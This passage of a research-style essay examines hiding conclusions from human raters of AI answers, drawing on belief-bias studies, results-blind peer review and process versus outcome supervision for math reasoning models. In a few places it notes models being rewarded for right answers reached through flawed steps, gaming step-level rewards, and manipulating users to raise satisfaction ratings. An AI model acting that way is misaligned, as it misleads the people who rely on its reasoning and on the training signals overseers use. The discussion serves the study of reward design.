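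A rater who lives a thousand miles from the crossroads has no stake in the answer but may still hate roundabouts. Choosing raters with no opinion avoids leakage, because nothing has to be hidden from them, but they may check the reasoning less well. They may know too little about roads, for example, to notice that B ignored the steep approach.

### Withholding the consequences

It is easiest to hide consequences from raters by collecting grades before the consequences occur. Raters grade A and B before the town builds anything, and the developer records the date of each grade. For a past decision, the developer has to remove the accident figures and check whether raters already know about them, since a local resident may remember the two crashes on ice. Changing the town's name would help, but raters may still recognize the town from details such as the steep road, and removing those details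 would change the argument.

The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome, as it can in negligence cases in court, so a developer should collect plans that succeeded as well as plans that failed. Even if all of this works, the rater can still see that B recommends a roundabout, so belief bias remains.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared the grades of human raters who saw an AI answer's conclusion with the grades of raters who had it hidden from them. Several recent AI studies withheld outcomes, but only as a precaution.

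*Thinking Inertia* (2026) comes closest to outcome-blind rating. Five raters saw a question and the text a model had written before its answer, but not the answer or whether it was correct. They agreed well, with a reliability score of 0.873 out of 1, but they were sorting texts into categories such as "explicit reasoning" and "paraphrase-only", not judging how good an argument was. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), six volunteers marked whether a model had changed its approach to a mathematics problem, without being told whether its answer was right. In *RECAP* (2026), raters ranked chains of reasoning about images. The researchers hid the answer key but left the model's final answer visible, and told raters not to use it when judging whether the reasoning fitted the image. None of these studies had a comparison group of raters who saw the hidden information.

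Medical researchers have often compared assessors who know which treatment a patient received with assessors who don't, with mixed results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that trials exaggerated the benefits of treatment when assessors knew the treatment and had to make a subjective judgment. For yes-or-no judgments, the odds ratios in those trials were on average 0.64 times those in trials with blind assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), where a lower ratio means a larger apparent benefit. An analysis that combined subjective and objective measures found no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* describes a study that compared both kinds of assessor within the same trials and found that those who knew the treatment reported benefits 0.2 standard deviations larger on subjective scales.

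But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no average difference in reported drug harms between those with and without blinding, even when assessors had to make subjective judgments. Hiding information from a judge can reduce bias, but a developer can't use this evidence to estimate how much it would help with arguments about roundabouts.

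### An experiment that would test the method

A direct test needs arguments whose quality is known in advance. For each of about 40 disputed questions with a reasonable case on both sides, specialists could write a sound argument for each recommendation and a copy of it with an error inserted. Researchers would ask raters for their views a week before the test and randomly assign each rater to one of five groups.

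| Group | What raters receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The argument and its recommendation | Measures the ordinary bias |
| Instruction | The full answer, with a request to ignore the recommendation | Tests whether asking is enough |
| Cut | The argument without its recommendation | Tests hiding the conclusion |
| Control cut | The recommendation, but with another sentence of similar length missing | Tests whether removing text changes grades by itself |
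| Delayed | The cut version, then the recommendation after the first grade | Records what raters change |

The first measure is bias, which is how much higher raters grade arguments they agree with than equally good arguments they disagree with. The second is discernment, which is how much higher they grade sound arguments than flawed ones. Hiding the conclusion succeeds if it reduces bias without reducing discernment. If both fall, raters were using the conclusion to find errors, and the developer has to decide whether fairer grades justify having raters miss more errors.

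After grading, raters in the cut group would guess each recommendation. If they guess correctly 75% of the time and act on their guesses, they should show about half the bias of the full-answer group. A much smaller bias would suggest that they give less weight to guesses they are unsure of.

Leakage also affects how many raters the experiment needs. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' study, complete believers and complete disbelievers differed by about 1.2 points on a six-point scale. Suppose the full-answer group shows the same gap, grades within each side have a standard deviation of 1.2, and each person grades one argument. If raters guess the hidden conclusion correctly 75% of the time, hiding it should shrink the gap by 0.6 points, and researchers would need about 500 raters across the full-answer and cut groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If raters guess correctly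 90% of the time, the gap would shrink by only 0.24 points, and researchers would need about 3,100 raters. Having each person grade several arguments would reduce both numbers.

Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's ratings and test it on new arguments, including sound ones for unpopular recommendations. They should also vary the length and confidence of those arguments while keeping the reasoning the same. If the model trained on ratings of arguments with the conclusion cut rewards length or confidence more than the other models do, hiding the conclusion has replaced some of the belief bias with a bias towards style.

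## Peer review with the results withheld

Scientific journals have been trying something close to this experiment since the 1970s, with experts as the raters. Reviewers grade a paper's reasoning, including whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. The study's result corresponds to the conclusion of an AI answer, and a journal can hide it by sending reviewers the paper without its results and discussion sections.

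### The same methods with different results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 reviewers a short paper about a made-up experiment. In it, preschool children received toys for solving puzzles, and the researchers checked whether the children still liked puzzles after the toys stopped. Mahoney chose reviewers from a journal that promoted using rewards to change behaviour, so he could presume which result they hoped for.

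Every copy of the manuscript had the same introduction and methods. One group of reviewers read that the rewarded children stayed interested, and a second read that the children lost interest. A third group got no results, and Mahoney told them that the missing sections were still in preparation. Two more groups read ambiguous results, each with a discussion that favoured a different side. In total, 67 reviewers replied, 12 to 14 in each group. On the scale for recommendations, 0 means reject, 2 means accept with major revisions, 4 means accept with minor revisions and 6 means accept.

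| What reviewers saw | Rating of the methods (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) | Noticed an error in the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The last column came about by accident. Mahoney had overlooked a typing error in the methods section, which impossibly divided eight children into groups of three. Reviewers who read welcome results were about a third as likely to notice the error as those who read unwelcome ones, and they rated the same methods much higher.

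The experiments on belief bias couldn't show how carefully raters check an argument when its conclusion is hidden. Mahoney's reviewers without results behaved more like those who saw welcome results, recommending the paper about as strongly, and only 36% noticed the error. But the groups are so small that the gap between this and the 71% among reviewers who saw unwelcome results could be chance. The reviewers without results also had only one clue to the error, while everyone else could also see a table with data for 12 children, which contradicted the eight in the methods section.

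Reviewers also disagreed about the methods. They had predicted an agreement of 0.69, where 1 is perfect, but across the five groups it was 0.03. Hiding the results can remove a prejudice that reviewers share, but it doesn't make them judge methods by the same standard.

Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010) ran a larger trial on a question that gave reviewers less reason to take sides. As Science News' *Journal bias* describes, they invented a study of whether patients need another 24 hours of antibiotics after surgery. One treatment did better in one version of the paper, and neither did better in the other. Doctors were still debating the question, so either result would have been useful to them. The researchers planted the same five errors in both versions and sent the papers to more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals.

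At the first journal, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the paper when one treatment did better, compared with 71% when neither did. At the second, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers scored the identical methods 8.24 with the positive result and 7.53 without it, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. On average, they caught 0.41 of the five errors in the positive version, about half the 0.85 they caught in the other, so both groups missed more than four. No group read the paper without results, so the trial can't show whether a positive result made reviewers less critical or a disappointing one made them more critical.

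A recent experiment suggests that experts may care more about whether a study's results are statistically significant than about whether they confirm the hypothesis. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* reports that Schiekiera and colleagues (2025) asked clinical psychologists how likely they were to submit, read or cite various studies. The psychologists gave lower ratings to abstracts with nonsignificant results, and kept those ratings when they had time to reconsider, but they did not give lower ratings to abstracts whose results contradicted the hypothesis. These ratings partly reflect what people expect to help a career, so they are weaker evidence about how the psychologists judge quality.

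Records of real submissions show less bias. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson, Rennie and colleagues, 2002) found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results after adjusting for study quality. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are consistent with anything from no bias to a large one. Authors also hold papers back before any reviewer sees them. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey in which 15 of 26 researchers who had not written up their null results (results showing no clear effect) said such results had little chance of publication.

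### Why a positive result excuses a weak method

Reviewers have a partial defence, because many flaws, such as too few participants, make a study less likely to detect a real effect. The flaw may explain why such a study found nothing, whereas authors who found an effect can say that they succeeded despite the flaw. Button and colleagues argue that this reasoning looks sensible for a single study but fails across many.

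Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies, 100 of which test for an effect that is real. Each study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The studies will produce 20 true findings and 45 false ones, so only 31% of the positive results will be right. If the chance of detecting a real effect were 80%, the studies would produce 80 true findings and the same 45 false ones, and 64% of the positive results would be right. A method that often misses real effects therefore also makes positive results less trustworthy, and a reviewer who excuses this weakness because the result was positive does so when it is most harmful.

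### Deciding before the results exist

Journals have two main ways of withholding results. In results-free review, authors finish the study and then submit the paper without its results or discussion. Reviewers decide whether to accept it in principle, then see the full paper. BMC Psychology tried this from 2016 to 2020, and its reviewers used the second stage to check that the results and conclusions did not depart without justification from the original question and method.

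Registered Reports go further, because nobody has any results to hide. *Decisions, decisions* and the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describe the steps:

1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses and planned methods before they collect the data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the planned study could answer it. They can ask for changes while there is still time to make them.
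3. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the authors find, provided that they carry out the study as agreed.
4. The authors collect and analyse the data, then add the results and discussion.
5. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan, that any agreed quality checks worked and that the conclusions are justified. They can't reject the paper because the result is dull or unwelcome.

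Under ordinary review, an author with a null result has a reason to try other analyses until one shows an effect. The journal's commitment to publish, made in the third step, largely removes that reason. Four political scientists whose study found no effect told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that they were relieved it would still be published.

Hiding authors' names can stop reviewers from favouring a famous university, but they still see the results. Mahoney's reviewers didn't know who had written the paper, and the results influenced them anyway. It is also unclear whether hiding names changes much by itself. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled three trials on the quality of reviews and found a difference of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.36). Three other trials found no clear effect on how often reviewers recommended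 rejection.

### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

The most striking evidence for Registered Reports is that their results support the expected outcome much less often than those of standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 standard papers in psychology. The results supported it in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers.

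The 96% figure is hard to believe as a picture of all the research psychologists do. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would have to detect 96% of real effects to produce it. If half of all hypotheses were true, and studies detected 80% of real effects with a 5% rate of false alarms, about 43% of results would be positive. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the closeness to 44% may be a coincidence, but ordinary research should produce a literature with many negative results.

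The gap can't isolate the effect of withholding results, because authors choose this format and may choose it for hypotheses they already doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Matching makes the papers more alike, but it can't account for what their authors privately expected.

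A lower rate of positive results also doesn't show that the research is better. To test whether it is, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to grade 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals. According to the Center for Open Science, each researcher graded the introduction and methods on eight criteria before seeing the results. They graded seven more criteria after reading the results, and another four after reading the title and abstract.

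Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. They scored substantially higher on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality. They scored only slightly higher on the novelty of the question, and that estimate was uncertain enough that standard papers could be a little better. Comparing papers by the same lead authors partly answers the objection that Registered Reports attract careful researchers, but an author may still save the best-planned project for this format.

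This result is also difficult to apply to AI ratings. Reviewers of a Registered Report can correct the method before anyone uses it, so their early advice may be why the study is better. Someone who grades a finished AI answer with its conclusion removed gives no such advice. Results-free review of completed studies is a closer comparison, but there is much less evidence for it.

A randomised trial could separate some of these explanations. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists a US award for a randomised trial of Registered Reports. The same grant now supports a narrower trial, described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. In half of the trial, when reviewers ask for new data or analyses, authors can submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal can accept the paper before they carry it out. The other half follows the usual procedure.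 In the 2025 pilot, seven journals randomised 24 manuscripts, but only five of them had received a final decision by the end of May. The pilot showed that journals can run such a trial, but it has not yet measured whether early acceptance improves anything.

### When journals hid finished results

In 2016, *Comparative Political Studies* published a special issue whose reviewers and editors chose the papers without seeing any results. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, report that the journal received 19 submissions, sent ten to reviewers and accepted three. Reviewers did not seem to mind the missing results, as they turned down 37% of requests, compared with the journal's usual 47%. Their reports concentrated on theory and on whether the design suited the theory, and the journal's regular editors thought the reports were better than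 average. The same papers did not also go through ordinary review, so nobody knows whether withholding the results led to better decisions.

*Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, gives early figures from BMC Psychology. For 14 of the first 50 submissions, the authors agreed to take part. The first decision took an average of 46 days, compared with 82 for the journal's standard submissions, but only six papers had reached that stage. Those papers may also have been unusual, since most authors did not take part.

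The best recent test comes from journalism. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, Tullett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 413 journalists, editors, journalism teachers and graduate students to read summaries of real psychology studies with or without the results, and asked how interested they were in reporting on the studies. Some studies had findings that fitted the participants' beliefs, and some had findings that other researchers had replicated.

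Participants preferred the replicable studies whether or not they saw the results, and hiding the results showed potential to reduce their preference for agreeable findings. A test of outcome-blind rating should measure both whether raters can still recognize good studies and whether they favor agreeable findings less. But participants rated how much they wanted to cover a study, and a journalist can want to cover a study for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its reasoning.

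### Strange results, exploratory work and safe designs

Results sometimes reveal an error that the method does not. Findley and colleagues discuss a 2014 paper on whether canvassers could increase support for gay marriage. The paper reported an effect far larger and more lasting than nearly all earlier research on persuasion would suggest, and it was later retracted over alleged fraud. Findley and colleagues speculate that reviewers who hadn't seen the result might have asked harder questions about how the data were collected. That is possible, but those reviewers also wouldn't have known how unusual the effect was, which was the best reason to suspect the paper.

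Mahoney's accidental error complicates this, because it shows that a clue in the results helps only reviewers who are inclined to look for one. The table of results gave reviewers a second chance to notice that the number of children was wrong. Reviewers who disliked the results made good use of that chance, but those who liked the results had the same table and caught the error least often of all.

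The usual reply is that reviewers see the results at the second stage. This second review catches broken equipment or a failed quality check, particularly if the authors agreed on the checks in advance. It helps less when a result is merely odd, because the journal has already promised to publish. The regular editors of *Comparative Political Studies* complained to The Monkey Cage that reviewers normally ask for extra analyses before recommending a paper, and couldn't do so without any data. The editors said they were unlikely to repeat the experiment.

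Exploratory research fits the procedure badly because researchers decide what to ask partly by looking at the data, so there may be little worth reviewing beforehand. The special issue attracted no qualitative studies, although its editors had tried to recruit some. Jacobs (2019) argues for extending results-blind review to qualitative and observational work, but the editors thought it an awkward fit for descriptive or ethnographic research. They favoured making it optional and feared that requiring it would make social science more uniform.

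They also worried that the format would favor safe designs. A reviewer approving a study without its results must believe that even a null result would be interesting. That is easier for a small step beyond existing work than for a risky study that would matter only if it succeeded. The available data are mildly reassuring. In Soderberg and colleagues' study, researchers thought Registered Reports were about as novel as other papers, and O'Mahony found few differences in citation rates. Reviewers for the special issue gave dull proposals little chance. But all of this evidence comes from studies that researchers proposed, so it leaves out any risky ones they never submitted.

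### Reading a method apart from its result

The result changed how peer reviewers graded the method, even though they were experts and the review was anonymous, and a favourable result led them to overlook errors. A developer who hires specialists to grade AI answers should expect the same problem. Settling the grade before revealing the result is practical, since journals have done it with real papers and careers at stake.

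Peer review gives less reason to expect that hiding results will make close comparisons reliable. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 experiments in working peer review systems. Many procedural changes affected what reviewers or authors did but had little effect on reviewers' judgments. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, which is what raters have to do when they choose between two competent AI answers.

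The largest difference is that a methods section needn't reveal the result, while an argument usually gives away its conclusion, as answer B does. Some AI answers contain something like a methods section. One might propose to compare serious crashes at fifty crossroads before and after each became a roundabout, and explain how to allow for changes in traffic. The rater who hates roundabouts can grade that plan fairly, because the result could favor roundabouts or count against them.

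A developer could follow the order of a Registered Report by having the model write a plan and raters give it a final grade before the model carries it out. This would suit tasks such as analysing data or designing an experiment. It would help little with a philosophical argument or personal advice, where most of the work is finding reasons, and the reasons suggest a conclusion once the model writes them down.

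Even a plan can be written to fit a result that is already known. Some reviewers for the special issue refused to believe that the papers were truly results-free, and the regular editors warned that authors could rewrite a design after seeing what they had found. Similarly, a model that has read the published research on roundabouts may choose the comparison that it already expects to favour them, and a rater who sees only the plan would have no result to make them question that choice.

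## Grading every step or only the final answer

Most experiments on grading an AI model's reasoning step by step use mathematics, where a developer can check both the answer and the steps that lead to it. A journal reviewer can read a method without learning the result, but most lines of a worked solution contain a small result. The researchers therefore didn't try to hide outcomes from their graders, and instead compared feedback on every step with feedback on the final answer alone.

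### Two mistakes that cancel out

Suppose a school buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 2 pencils to each of 5 pupils, leaving 26. A language model gets 26 in the solution below, but its second step is 2 too high and its third is 2 too low.

| Step | What the model writes | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 pencils given away | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 38 pencils bought | Correct | Incorrect |
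| 3 | 38 − 10 = 26 pencils left | Correct | Incorrect |

The labels follow the definitions in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, so every step of this solution is labeled "correct". A process-supervised reward model learns to predict whether all the steps so far are right, so its labels are "incorrect" from the first mistake onward. A program can produce the outcome labels by comparing 26 with the answer key, but process labels originally had to come from people.

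A process-supervised model gives each step a probability of being right. To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine these into one score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If the model gives the three pencil steps 0.98, 0.10 and 0.30, the solution scores their product, 0.03. A solution with three steps at 0.98 scores 0.94. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions, since 20 steps at 0.98 score 0.67. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, which made almost no difference.

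### The first full comparison

Uesato and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and trace error. Trace error is the share of a model's correctly answered solutions that contain at least one wrong step, and they estimated it by having people check each model's solutions to 200 problems. In one of these solutions, a model calculating how many face masks a man uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

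Each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers then picked one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. The table shows some of the results.

| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
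| Rewards for right final answers | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for right final answers | Outcome-supervised model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Rewards from an outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process-supervised model | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models got almost the same share of problems wrong, but the one trained only on final answers made many more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. Uesato and colleagues report a trace error of 12.4% at best for reinforcement learning on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

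That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding final answers, because the model with 12.4% trace error had never trained on people's worked solutions. The model in the fourth row had imitated those solutions before it trained on final answers, and its trace error was 3.7%. So rewarding final answers doesn't necessarily spoil good reasoning that a model has already learned.

The trace error rates are also rough. Two people graded each solution, and the rates average their judgments. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both graders marked it, and rise to 22.8% if one grader were enough. The equivalent range for the 3.8% is 0.5% to 7.1%, so the two ranges overlap.

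Uesato and colleagues unexpectedly found that their outcome-supervised reward model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time but final-answer labels only 77% of the time, even though it was trained only on final-answer labels. They suspect that it was easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself. This would explain why rewards from that model led to much lower trace error than rewards for right answers did. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because in arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

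### 800,000 graded steps

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from a collection called MATH, and far more human labels. People graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped grading each solution at its first negative step. The researchers trained a process-supervised model on these labels and had it pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its picks had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a process-supervised model chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised model.

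These figures count right final answers and don't measure trace error. Step labels therefore won by the standard that should have favoured outcome labels.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, though. The outcome-supervised model had more than ten times as many, chosen at random, while the people grading steps had mostly received wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to remove this difference. They used their large process-supervised model in place of human graders and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

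- the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- its verdict on whether the whole solution was free of mistakes
- a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results whether the researchers used 1 solution per problem or 200. The verdict on the whole solution came second, ahead of the final-answer check, because it gave no credit to solutions like the one about pencils. Step labels therefore seem to help both by withholding credit for lucky answers and by showing where a solution went wrong. But the large model had learned from the human graders, so this experiment couldn't reveal any mistakes that most graders shared.

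Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In their own data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and larger numbers of step labels did better than outcome labels.

### The graders could see the answer

Neither experiment used outcome-blind graders. Uesato and colleagues showed graders a complete reference solution beside the model's solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing graders towards one way of solving the problem, but gave them the correct final answer because it sometimes helped them resolve their own misunderstandings.

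Later papers have followed this practice. *GRACE* (2023), a paper on steering a model's reasoning as it writes, reused Uesato and colleagues' instructions and showed graders the reference solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well AI models check difficult mathematics, also gave its expert graders reference answers and reminded them that other approaches could be valid.

The answer key helps graders most when a solution ends in the wrong answer, because they then know there is a mistake to find. In Lightman and colleagues' data, only 14.2% of solutions ended in the right answer, so a grader would soon have learned to expect a mistake even without reading ahead.

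Solutions with right answers are harder to grade. In Uesato and colleagues' training data, which came from problems the model usually got wrong, pairs of graders agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. When people later checked only right-answer solutions, pairs agreed 87% of the time on whether there was any mistake at all. Because most of those solutions had no mistakes, graders would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.915 for the first task and 0.34 for the second. Uesato and colleagues explain that wrong-answer solutions often contain one clear mistake, while mistakes in right-answer solutions can be subtler. Both groups of graders had the reference solution, so we can't tell from these figures whether seeing it helped or hurt.

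A grader who sees from the answer key that the final answer is right may read the earlier steps leniently, as supervisors seem to have done with the trainee whose patient recovered. A full reference solution may also make graders too strict with unfamiliar methods. Uesato and colleagues at first asked graders to rewrite each wrong step, and some rewrites stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model had been following a different, valid approach. The researchers report this informally and give no count.

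No published study appears to have had people grade the same steps with and without the answer key, so the size of either effect is unknown. Such a study should report results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. For example, a set of 1,000 solutions might include 860 with wrong answers and 20 that reach the right answer despite a mistake in the steps. The percentages below are invented to show what could happen.

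| Solutions that contain a mistake | Caught by graders with the key | Caught by graders without it |
|---|---|---|
| 860 with a wrong answer | 774 (90%) | 645 (75%) |
| 20 with a right answer | 8 (40%) | 15 (75%) |
| All 880 | 782 (89%) | 660 (75%) |

Graders with the key look much better overall, but the key makes them worse at catching the 20 flawed solutions that have correct final answers. Those 20 are the main reason to pay people to check for mistakes, because a program could have rejected the other 860 by checking their final answers.

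A developer could get both benefits by borrowing the procedure for fingerprint examiners and having graders mark every step before they see the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a more modest precaution. Its annotators answered two separate questions, whether the final answer was right and where the first mistake was, so they could record a right answer with a faulty step. One practice example was a physics solution that drops an object from a height of 2R when the problem gives R, and later makes an unrelated mistake. Annotators had to mark the first mistake even though the second determined the final answer. Separate questions make it clear that a right answer doesn't prove the steps are right, but annotators who know the answer may still grade the steps leniently.

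### Letting the answer label the steps

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one of the most widely used methods. A program takes a solution as far as a given step, has a model finish it many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer:

$$\text{label for a step} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from that step}}$$

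Suppose a model continues the pencil solution eight times from each step. After the first step, which is right, seven continuations might reach 26. After the second, most would correctly subtract 10 from 38 and get 28, so perhaps one would reach 26. After the third, only the answer remains to be stated, so all eight would give 26 and the label for "38 − 10 = 26" would be a perfect 1.

The method caught the first mistake but approved the second. It can also approve a wrong step because a strong model corrects it later, or mark down a good step because a weak model can't finish the problem. Because the program checks only the final answer, these labels are outcome feedback spread over the steps, even though labeling each step makes the result look like process supervision.

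Reports conflict on how well continuation labels work. According to the same survey, a version of the method outperformed human annotation in mathematical problem solving. But *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. Labels from an AI judge came second and continuation labels came last, even though the human dataset was the smallest and the continuation dataset was the largest. *SCAN* (2025) also describes continuation labels as a source of considerable noise. The results may differ because the tests measure different things. Occasionally crediting a flawed step because it happened to lead to the right answer does little harm if the goal is to pick right answers, but more if the goal is to find mistakes.

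In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a different kind of evidence against relying on final answers. They had a model write out its checks of many solutions, then trained one smaller checker only on checks that matched people's labels on every step, and another on all checks that reached the right final verdict, even if for the wrong reasons. The second checker had almost twice as many training examples (128,000 against 65,000) but was substantially worse at guiding another model towards right answers.

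They also found that a checker trained on about 8,000 of Lightman and colleagues' step labels did better on ProcessBench than conventional step models trained on about a hundred times as many. Hiring careful people and hiding the answer key from them is more realistic if a developer needs only a thousand graded solutions.

### The case for checking only the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the most successful recent method for training models to reason, mostly grades the final answer rather than the steps. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit this approach with substantial gains in mathematics and programming, and cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

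In one common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the program converts the reward into an "advantage":

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and it applies the same advantage to every word of a solution. If the pencil solution is one of the two right ones, training reinforces "3 × 12 = 38" as strongly as "5 × 2 = 10".

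A program that checks only the final answer still usually gives most of the reward to sound reasoning. Suppose a model writes 200 solutions, and all 100 sound ones reach the right answer but only 5 of the 100 flawed ones do. About 95% of the reward then goes to sound reasoning. Neither beliefs about the answer nor a confident tone can affect the program's grades, and it costs almost nothing to run. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-based method used between one and four tokens (short pieces of text) of human supervision per problem, compared with hundreds for imitating worked solutions.

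Checking answers also doesn't require anyone to understand how the model found them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a developer can measure the power use and area of a finished layout, while someone grading each step would need detailed expertise. A step grader may also reject a good method because it is unfamiliar. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise.

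The case for grading only the final answer weakens when a flawed argument can easily reach the right answer. If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether to build a roundabout, a model can be right by guessing. If the flawed solutions in the example were right half the time, 50 of the 150 rewarded solutions would be flawed. The case weakens further when bad behaviour improves the measured result. Uesato and colleagues point out that manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction, which is one reason some researchers want raters to decide whether to approve an action without considering what happens afterwards.

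### Mistakes behind right answers

The share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer can be high outside arithmetic. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the 2023 paper of the same name, tests whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a text it was given. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This differs from trace error, which is the share of solutions with right answers that contain a mistake. In one of the benchmark's examples, the model ignored the text and used something it had memorised, which happened to agree with the expected answer. In another, the model made mistakes, partly recognised them and corrected its conclusion. A grader might reasonably be more forgiving of the second solution, but a final-answer check gives both the same grade.

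However, rewarding steps doesn't guarantee better steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K with rewards for steps, for final answers or for a mixture of the two. Validity in the table is the share of solutions, across 45 test questions, that had well-formed reasoning with no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

| What earned the reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning |
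|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding steps produced more right answers but less valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract describes the reasoning as more valid. The reasoning may have been less valid because the program compared the numbers in each step with the calculations in a reference solution and rewarded the share that matched, so the model could earn rewards for the right calculations without connecting them properly. The model's solutions were often too long, and some repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The graders in this experiment were even further from being outcome-blind than Uesato and colleagues' were, because they had a key for every step. Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once and caution that the differences are only indicative. With 45 questions,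 the gap between 22% and 40% is only eight solutions.

### Step models that approve too much

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that a leading process reward model approved 69.3% of the wrong steps in a standard test while rejecting only 4.3% of the right ones. They attribute this to the training data, because a solution with a single mistake is wrong even though most of its steps may be right. In Lightman and colleagues' data, 73.1% of steps were correct although only 14.2% of solutions ended correctly, so a model can do fairly well in training by approving most steps. This is enough to produce generous scores even if the human graders were never lenient.

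Wrongly approving a bad solution does more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and a fraction α of the incorrect ones, and a developer picks at random from those it accepts. If a share p of all solutions are correct, the chance that the chosen one is correct can't exceed:

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Generating more solutions doesn't raise this limit. If the checker instead rejects some correct solutions but accepts no incorrect ones, the developer only has to generate more until one passes.

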